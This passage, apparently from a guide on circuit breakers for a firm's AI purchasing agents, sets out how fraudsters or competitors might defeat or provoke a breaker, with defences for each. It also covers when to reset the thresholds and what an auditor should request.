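Sometimes Calder will need to turn the breaker off for maintenance. The software could turn it back on after four hours unless two people extend the time. While it is off, the hourly spending cap could fall from £100,000 to £50,000, which would still leave room for normal buying.

### People who try to defeat a breaker

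The tests so far cover only accidental faults. A dishonest seller, employee or competitor may look for activity that the breaker doesn't measure, or try to trip it on purpose.

| Method | Defence | Cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Split activity across accounts | Add up linked accounts, and cap all new sellers together | Honest new sellers wait longer |
| Change prices slowly | Compare with a fixed or outside reference | Somebody has to keep the reference up to date |
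| Supply false data | Compare independent sources | Extra data feeds, and more stops when they disagree |
| Provoke a halt | Limit how much one party can add to the measure | Slower detection of faults that affect one party |

**Splitting.** Calder limits a new seller to 20 orders until its first delivery, which keeps the loss from one fake shop to £1,000, but somebody with 50 fake shops could take £50,000. Applying the limit to the combined orders of shops that share an owner or bank account helps, but a careful fraudster will hide the links. Calder could also limit all new sellers combined to 200 undelivered orders, which would keep the total loss to £10,000. If honest newcomers usually account for 150 of those orders, some of them would have to wait in a busy week.

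**Slow change.** Suppose Calder's breaker halts purchasing if a supplier's prices rise more than 2% above the previous day's prices for the same goods. A supplier that raises its prices by 1% every day never trips it. After 60 days its prices are about 82% higher (1.01^60 ≈ 1.82), and if it has 5% of Calder's orders, it has collected about £1.1 million extra. A breaker that halts when prices rise more than 4% above a fixed reference would trip on the fourth day.

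If the baseline is a longer average, the supplier can still avoid tripping the breaker by raising prices more slowly, as in the 5p-a-day rise described earlier. The fixed reference would catch the slower rise too, but it would also halt legitimate price rises unless somebody regularly updated it.

**False data.** If one person can change the figures the breaker uses, its threshold offers no protection. Calder can compare bank records with suppliers' invoices and halt if they disagree. If each source is independently wrong 1% of the time, they will disagree about 2% of the time, which could mean many false halts. With three independent sources, Calder could continue as long as two agreed. Two or more would be wrong at once only about 0.03% of the time.

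The sources have to be separate. The US market-wide halt depends on the S&P 500, which one company calculates in three data centres, with an alert if the results differ. The MWCB Working Group still considered the index a single point of failure, because the same company ran all three. It recommended that an independent organisation also calculate the index, and the company said it intended to arrange this.

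**Provoked halts.** A competitor may gain from stopping Calder's buying, even without stealing anything. If Calder halts at 13 bad orders in an hour, one client could stop buying for everyone by falsely reporting 13 correct deliveries as wrong. If Calder counted at most three reports from each client, at least five clients would have to complain before it halted. But a real fault that affected only one client would then never trip this breaker, so Calder would need a separate one that halts only that client's orders.

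A measure that covers many items is harder to move than a single price. In December 2020 a burst of orders pushed the price of a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. The MWCB Working Group cited this as a reason to base the market-wide halt on an index rather than on one traded product. A breaker based only on the fund's price would have measured a jump of nearly 4%, though nothing in the group's account suggests that anyone caused it deliberately.

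Calder could also halt only after a breach has lasted ten minutes. Waiting that long would cost about £350 for the 5% price fault. It would cost £300,000 for an agent stuck in a loop spending £500 a second, unless something else stopped it, so the hourly cap has to act at once.

Repeated halts can do more lasting damage if they persuade staff to loosen the threshold or switch off the breaker. Calder should investigate who gained from each halt and leave provoked halts out of the figures it uses to set the threshold. Keeping exact thresholds private makes halts harder to provoke but also makes the system harder for clients to judge, though an auditor can examine the thresholds confidentially.

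The European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to simulate cyber-attacks on their systems every year. Calder could extend this by asking people who did not build the breaker to try to defeat it on a test copy. Their most useful result would be the largest loss they could cause without triggering a halt. For instance, a 0.5% overpayment would cost £5,000 a day and trip the £51 breaker only about once a month. Staff who checked a few orders after such a halt could easily dismiss it as a false alarm.

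### When to reset a breaker

A threshold can become wrong without anyone changing it. In 1988, a 250-point fall in the Dow, then about 12%, triggered the US market-wide halt. By 1997 the index had roughly tripled, so 250 points was about 4%. The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points that year, according to the MWCB Working Group, but that was still too low in October.

Calder would have a similar problem if its orders doubled to 40,000 a day and it kept using a one-day window. The standard error of the average would fall from 28p to 20p, so the £51 threshold would be five standard errors above normal instead of 3.5. Calder would have fewer false halts than it intended, but the loss before each real halt would double to £40,000.

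These are signs that a breaker needs a review:

- The number of false halts is far from what Calder expected.
- Order volume, the mix of goods or the normal variation in prices has changed.
- Calder has changed the agents' model, its suppliers or the source of its data.
- Staff are overriding the breaker more often.
- A temporary limit is still in place after its reason has gone, as at Citi.

One extra false halt is weak evidence that the settings are wrong. If Calder expects one false halt a year, it will have two or more in about 26% of years by chance, but four or more in only about 2%. Three years without any would happen about 5% of the time, so a long quiet period is also a reason to check the settings. ESMA's draft rules similarly require trading venues to use statistical evidence, where they have it, when changing their halts.

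Calder should also review the breaker before any major change, without waiting for the yearly review. The European Commission's RTS 6 requires a designated person to review material changes to live trading systems in advance. Staff may wrongly class a material change as minor, and the FCA found that some firms check past changes for this mistake.

### What an auditor should ask for

Naja and colleagues advise anyone assessing a trading agent to request every closed trade and a log of outages and configuration changes, because a summary return can hide both. An auditor of Calder's breaker could ask for:

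1. The current settings and every past change, with the reason, the people who approved it and the end date of any temporary change.
2. A record of every period when the breaker was off or its data were late.
3. Replay results on data that Calder did not use to choose the settings, including the number of independent days.
4. Detection delay and loss for each size of inserted fault, including the faults the breaker missed.
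5. The time the last live rehearsal took to stop orders, and the number that got through.
6. Every halt and override, with its cause and cost.
7. The bank records for a day the auditor picks at random, so that the auditor can recalculate the average price and compare it with the breaker's figure.
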